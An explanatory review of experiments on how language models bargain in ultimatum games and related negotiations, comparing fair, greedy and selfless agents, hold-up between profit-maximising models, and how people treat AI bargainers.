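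Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, caution that models with hard-coded agents are highly stylised, and that their results can depend on how strongly people copy higher earners. People may not copy higher earners at all. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what they earned. If people behave this way, AI proposers that always offer half might spread fair offers by example, even in conditions where Song and colleagues predict that they fail.

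## Do fair-minded models gain or lose against self-interested opponents?

A fair-minded model can lose money as proposer by offering more than the other side would have accepted, and as responder by accepting less than it could have held out for. Few experiments set a generous model directly against a selfish one, so part of the answer has to come from separate data on what models offer and what they accept.

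### What generous proposers give up

Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much money their six models could have kept as proposers but didn't. If the responder's minimum is a share m of the pot, the most a proposer can keep is 1 − m. A proposer that offers s keeps 1 − s if s is at least m, and nothing otherwise. The forgone share is the difference between the most the proposer could keep and what it does keep, divided by 1 − m. Against a minimum of 25%, an offer of 50% forgoes (75 − 50)/75, or a third, and an offer of 20% forgoes everything.

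The minimum is 25% for human responders. For AI responders, it is the proposing model's average for that sum and pairing, so each model in effect bargained with a copy of itself. The table gives the forgone share as a percentage, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | For a user, against an AI | For a user, against a person |
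|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 28 | not reported | 100 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 | 65 | 80 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 60 | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 47 | 77 | 56 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 96 | 97 | 50 | 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 65 | 45 | 58 |

Models can lose just as much by offering too little as by offering too much. The large Llama's 96% against an AI comes from offering too much. When Gemma advised a user who faced a person, it recommended offers below 25%. At least six of the 22 entries, including both entries of 100%, come mainly from offers that were too low. Generosity can't explain those six, although Araujo and Uhlig see the losses as possible evidence that training has made models too accommodating.

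Some entries in the table also depend on tiny differences between offers and minimums. When GPT-5 mini advised a user facing an AI, its estimated offers fell from about 1.7% of $10 to nearly 0% of $10,000. Its own average minimum acceptable offer in that setting was between 0.7% and 1%. An accepted offer of that size would cost the user almost nothing, yet the table records a loss of 96% because most offers fell just short of the average minimum. If most of the stated minimums were one cent and a few were several per cent, some offers below the average would still meet most of the individual minimums.

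The large Llama's 50% has a similar problem. Its estimated offers and minimums for a user facing an AI are both exactly 1 dollar at every sum. An offer equal to the minimum should count as accepted, so a rounding difference or a few stray answers probably decided which half of the money the user lost.

#### Insurance or overpayment?

The calculation also assumes that the proposer could have known the minimum. A proposer that doesn't know it may have good reason to offer half. Suppose it is dividing 100 dollars with one of these six models without knowing which, and each model refuses any offer below its average stated minimum.

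| Offer (dollars) | Models that accept | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 16.50 |
| 10 | 2 of 6 | 30.00 |
| 12 | 3 of 6 | 44.00 |
| 17 | 4 of 6 | 55.33 |
| 37 | 5 of 6 | 52.50 |
| 47 | 6 of 6 | 53.00 |
| 50 | 6 of 6 | 50.00 |

The best offer, 17 dollars, earns only 5.33 dollars more on average than an even split and carries a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. Many principals would accept the lower average to avoid that risk. If the responder is known to be GPT-5 mini, the proposer can offer 1 dollar and keep 99, so an even split earns 49 dollars less and avoids no risk.

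Some models overpay even when they could work out the minimum. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models act as buyers who invested in a deal and then named a price to an automated seller. The seller accepted any price of at least 500 dollars, and the highest possible profit averaged 137,000 dollars. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the lowest acceptable price every time.

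Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave up 65% and 23% of the attainable profit, mostly by offering far more than the seller's minimum. When the prompt explained how the seller would react, the losses fell to 27% and 4%. All four models were told to maximise profit, so Haiku's overpayment looks largely like a failure to work out the seller's minimum. Luna still overpaid after the explanation, and the experiment doesn't show why.

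### What a responder's minimum is worth

A proposer who knew that GPT-4o's stated minimum is 1 dollar out of 100 could keep 99. Against Mistral 7B, whose average minimum is 46.7%, the same proposer could apparently keep about 53. On these figures, the person Mistral 7B bargains for would get about 46 dollars more out of every 100 than the person GPT-4o bargains for.

The figure for Mistral is less precise than it looks, because its answers vary. Suppose it demands 50 in 80% of its answers and 33.50 in the rest, which also averages 46.70. A proposer who knew only the average and offered 47 would succeed a fifth of the time and earn 10.60 on average, while an offer of 50 would always succeed and earn 50.

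Averages across settings are also misleading because a model's minimum acceptable offer can vary with the stakes. The large Llama's overall minimum is 10%, but when it plays for itself against another AI, its estimated minimum ranges from about 2% of 10 dollars to about 53% of 10,000 dollars. A proposer who always offered 10% would overpay in the small game and get nothing in the large one. A model may also respond to a real offer differently than its stated minimum implies.

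### Greedy proposers against fair and selfless responders

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct contest in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless and had pairs of agents divide 10 dollars. If the responder refused, the same proposer made another offer, up to five in total. If all five failed, both got nothing. Each agent could see the earlier offers and answers but not the other's reasoning.

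The original experiment covered six models and 2,700 games. The researchers also ran a smaller check on four newer models, with ten games per setting. The table shows responders' total earnings from ten games against a greedy proposer, out of a possible $100. The same model played both roles, without special reasoning instructions.

| Model | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
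|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 53 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26 | 14 | 30 |

As responders, the three larger models earned 30 to 40 dollars more when told to be fair than when told to be selfless, because they refused offers. When told to be fair, Claude Opus 4.8 turned down four offers in every game and received half in the fifth round. The offers it refused averaged 2.50 dollars away from an even split. When told to be selfless, it accepted about 1 dollar straight away.

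Yadav and colleagues describe the greedy Opus proposer as proposing an even split to both fair and greedy responders. Their figures show that it kept at least 70% in its opening offers, as their definition of greed required, and that the even split came only at the end. GPT-5.4 nano was an exception to this pattern, as its greedy proposers kept most of the money even from fair responders, and its greedy responders lost two of their ten deals.

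Asking the agents to write out what both sides believed, wanted and intended helped some of the selfless responders. Gemini's total rose from 15 dollars to 45 and GPT-5.2's from 20 to 42, but Opus's barely changed. In the larger experiment, most of the method's effects disappeared once the researchers accounted for the similarity of repeated games, so there is little evidence that it helps in general.

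Greedy responders mostly failed to exploit fair proposers, but their demands often left both sides with nothing. In the original experiment, again without reasoning instructions, three of the six models reached a deal in all ten games, and the proposers kept between 43 and 51 dollars of the 100. The other three models reached a deal in only one to three games out of ten.

These agents were playing characters, so the results don't show how a model with its ordinary habits would fare. The ultimatum is also weaker over five rounds, because only the fifth offer is final and players lose nothing by refusing earlier ones.

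### Concessions within a group

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also compared generous models with programs built to win. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values, between 10 cents and 1 dollar, for the other colours. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and earned the value they added to their starting chips.

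Each group was made up of people (216 in total), GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, or Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that estimate the other players' private values, revise the estimates after each trade, and propose the trade they expect to gain most from. Bayesian groups captured 74% to 80% of the greatest possible gain. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o groups captured 62% and human groups 59%.

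GPT-4o and people ended with similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, up to five chips for one, and more often proposed trades that would lose them money. Other copies of the model usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

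Qian and colleagues warn that "more extractive counterparts" could exploit this concessionary style, but every group contained only one type of player, so they didn't test this. Generosity costs such a group little, since one copy receives what another gives away. An agent that gives five green chips for one of another colour gives up $2.50 for something worth at most $1. The rules of the game suggest that in a mixed group, a Bayesian agent would collect these gifts without returning any, because it accepts any trade that benefits it and never proposes one that doesn't.

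### How people treat a model that bargains for someone

Human opponents differ because they may act on what they believe about a model. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in pairs, including the ultimatum game. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players, but that player still received the money.

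People offered an average of 4.53 out of 10 when ChatGPT would be responding, compared with 4.81 for a human responder. They also demanded slightly more when ChatGPT was proposing, with an average minimum of 4.17 compared with 4.12. People whose decisions ChatGPT made therefore did a little worse in both roles. A proposer who learned that a model accepts $1 out of $100 could gain far more than these differences.

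Participants reported caring less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, which fits the lower offers. They may also have expected the model to accept less, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own personality made no difference to how others treated it.

Hiding the model's involvement made a difference. When people didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards people, although they expected others to delegate. They delegated about 41% of decisions to the model under these conditions. A principal may therefore lose a little by disclosing that a model is bargaining, apart from any effect of how the model plays.

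Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people were more likely to refuse disadvantageous offers from an AI than from a person, and reported more negative emotions about them. This and the slightly higher minimums make low offers riskier for a model than for a human proposer, which somewhat strengthens the case for a model to offer people a near-even split.

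### Does refusing bring better offers?

In the five-round games, greedy proposers conceded after several refusals. They may have been responding to the refusals or becoming cautious because the fifth offer was the last. Selfless responders usually accepted before that round, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) removed the extra rounds and had a single model play three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, each group got a fallback payoff.

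One game shows the pattern. The proposer's group would get the first figure in each row.

| Plan | Proposer | Group that made the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another option | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting group's representative voted no because the proposal offered 33, less than the fallback of 42, so everyone received the fallback. The proposer had tried for 77 and got 41, when it could have earned 57 by putting the last plan to the vote.

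The main experiment had 60 games, played by a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that the plan needed three votes, but only one copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. The proposer offered a plan that helped everyone in 6 of the 60 games without those counts and in 31 with them. All 37 of these plans passed, and the representatives who stood to lose voted down the other 83.

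The proposer thus did not improve its offer even when refusal was certain and it had all the information it needed to foresee this. With the counts, it did no better than random choice, since two of the four plans in every game helped everyone. A proposer that put the requested plan to the vote would have succeeded in all 60 games. Ali points out that proposers given the counts may only have picked an option marked "three", without taking votes into account.

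In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, the veto protected the groups from losses but rarely brought them a better deal. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, majority voting passed 15 of 24 plans, each at one group's expense. When all three groups had to agree, only two plans passed, and both helped everyone.

These refusals were easier than refusing 1 dollar in an ultimatum game, because voting no earned 42 points instead of 33 and the prompt showed both figures side by side. An ultimatum responder who refuses gets nothing, so she loses much more when proposers don't foresee her refusal. If the usual offer is 10%, over a quarter of proposers must adjust to her threshold before refusing everything under 40% earns her more than accepting the usual offer. If Qwen's proposers are typical, about a tenth would adjust unaided. The comparison is rough, because each game allowed one offer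 and no proposer could learn from a refusal.

### Final offers between profit-maximising models

Opus 5.5 and Sol easily predicted the other side's answer. In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues gave one model the role of a seller who could adapt a product to one buyer. Adapting it cost $8,000 and raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then named a price, and the seller could accept it or get nothing. This last step is an ultimatum game with the buyer as proposer.

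Economists call this danger hold-up. Once the seller has paid for the adaptation, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and a seller who cares only about money accepts. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt, so the extra value is never created.

The models played this way. In 864 games where the buyer was free to set the price, no seller adapted. All but two offers were 0 or 1 in the prompt's units, meaning at most 1,000 dollars, and sellers accepted every offer. When the researchers told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted, those buyers still offered no more than 1,000 dollars, even when the amounts were tripled and the product was worth 66,000. One seller explained that it expected the buyer to offer "about 0, which I would accept".

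People did better in Hoppe and Schmitz's laboratory experiment, which the study copied. Human sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs even without a contract.

The models' willingness to accept low offers as responders was expensive. Without adaptation, the two sides had 10,000 dollars to share, and the buyer took nearly all of it. With adaptation, they would have 14,000 dollars to share, which is 22,000 minus the seller's 8,000 cost of adapting. Suppose the buyer knew that the seller would refuse any price that gave it less than half of the net gain. After adapting, the seller would insist on a price of 15,000 dollars, and each side would end up with 7,000, compared with 5,000 each without adapting. The seller would therefore adapt, and the total would rise by 4,000 dollars, although the buyer would earn less than the 9,000 or 10,000 it got from a seller that accepted low offers.

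The seller's idea of fairness also matters. If it insisted only on half of the product's value and ignored the cost, it would get 11,000 − 8,000 = 3,000 if it adapted and 5,000 if it didn't, so it would still not adapt.

The instruction to maximise profit doesn't seem to explain the tiny offers. When the researchers removed it in a further experiment, sellers and buyers behaved almost exactly as before, although one of the experiment's two sets of wording still described the payoffs as profit. The result is striking because models often make near-even offers in ultimatum games. The business setting may be responsible, since models also keep more for themselves when a prompt presents a split as a currency exchange. But both models are also newer than nearly all the others tested, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

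### Can a model make its threshold credible?

Refusing low offers brings better ones only if proposers know what a model will refuse and expect it to do so consistently. Anyone can learn a model's usual minimum by bargaining with it repeatedly, and if it has no memory of earlier sessions, these trials don't affect a later negotiation. If the minimum is a fixed whole number of dollars out of 100, halving the range each time finds it in at most seven offers. A model that answers inconsistently, as Mistral does, takes many more.

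If proposers can test a model beforehand, this helps a firm model and hurts a soft one, because they can discover a minimum of 1 dollar as quickly as a higher one. Testing also reveals only the model's default behaviour. In Yadav and colleagues' games, Opus 4.8 ended up with half the money or a tenth of it, depending on whether its instructions made it fair or selfless. A proposer who had tested Opus beforehand would not know which version it was facing. The user of a soft model can claim that it has orders to refuse anything under 40%, so the user of a firm one has no easy way to prove that theirs is firm.

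A new version of a model can make what proposers have learned about it out of date. In Li and Shirado's comparison, DeepSeek's reasoning model demanded about twice as much as the model it was paired with. A proposer who kept offering 10% because the older model accepted it would be refused, and neither side would get anything. If the new version instead accepted lower offers, its users would keep getting good offers only until proposers tested it again.

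In one version of the hold-up experiment, a contract gave the buyer an option to purchase at 15,000 dollars, a price that covers the seller's cost. No seller adapted when the buyer could let the option lapse and make its own offer, but every seller did when the contract ruled out any later offer. Among people, an option that the buyer could let lapse still raised investment from 41.5% of pairs to 67.2%. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract price shaped what each side felt entitled to, but it had no such effect between the two models.

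A minimum written in a prompt resembles the escapable option, since the user can delete it once only a low offer is left. Yao and colleagues suggest that a firm whose agent must invest before bargaining should use an option that excludes renegotiation. The price has to be higher than both the cost of adapting the product and the value of the unadapted product, but lower than the value of the adapted one, so that the buyer purchases only if the seller has adapted it. The contract then protects the seller even if its agent would have accepted almost any offer.
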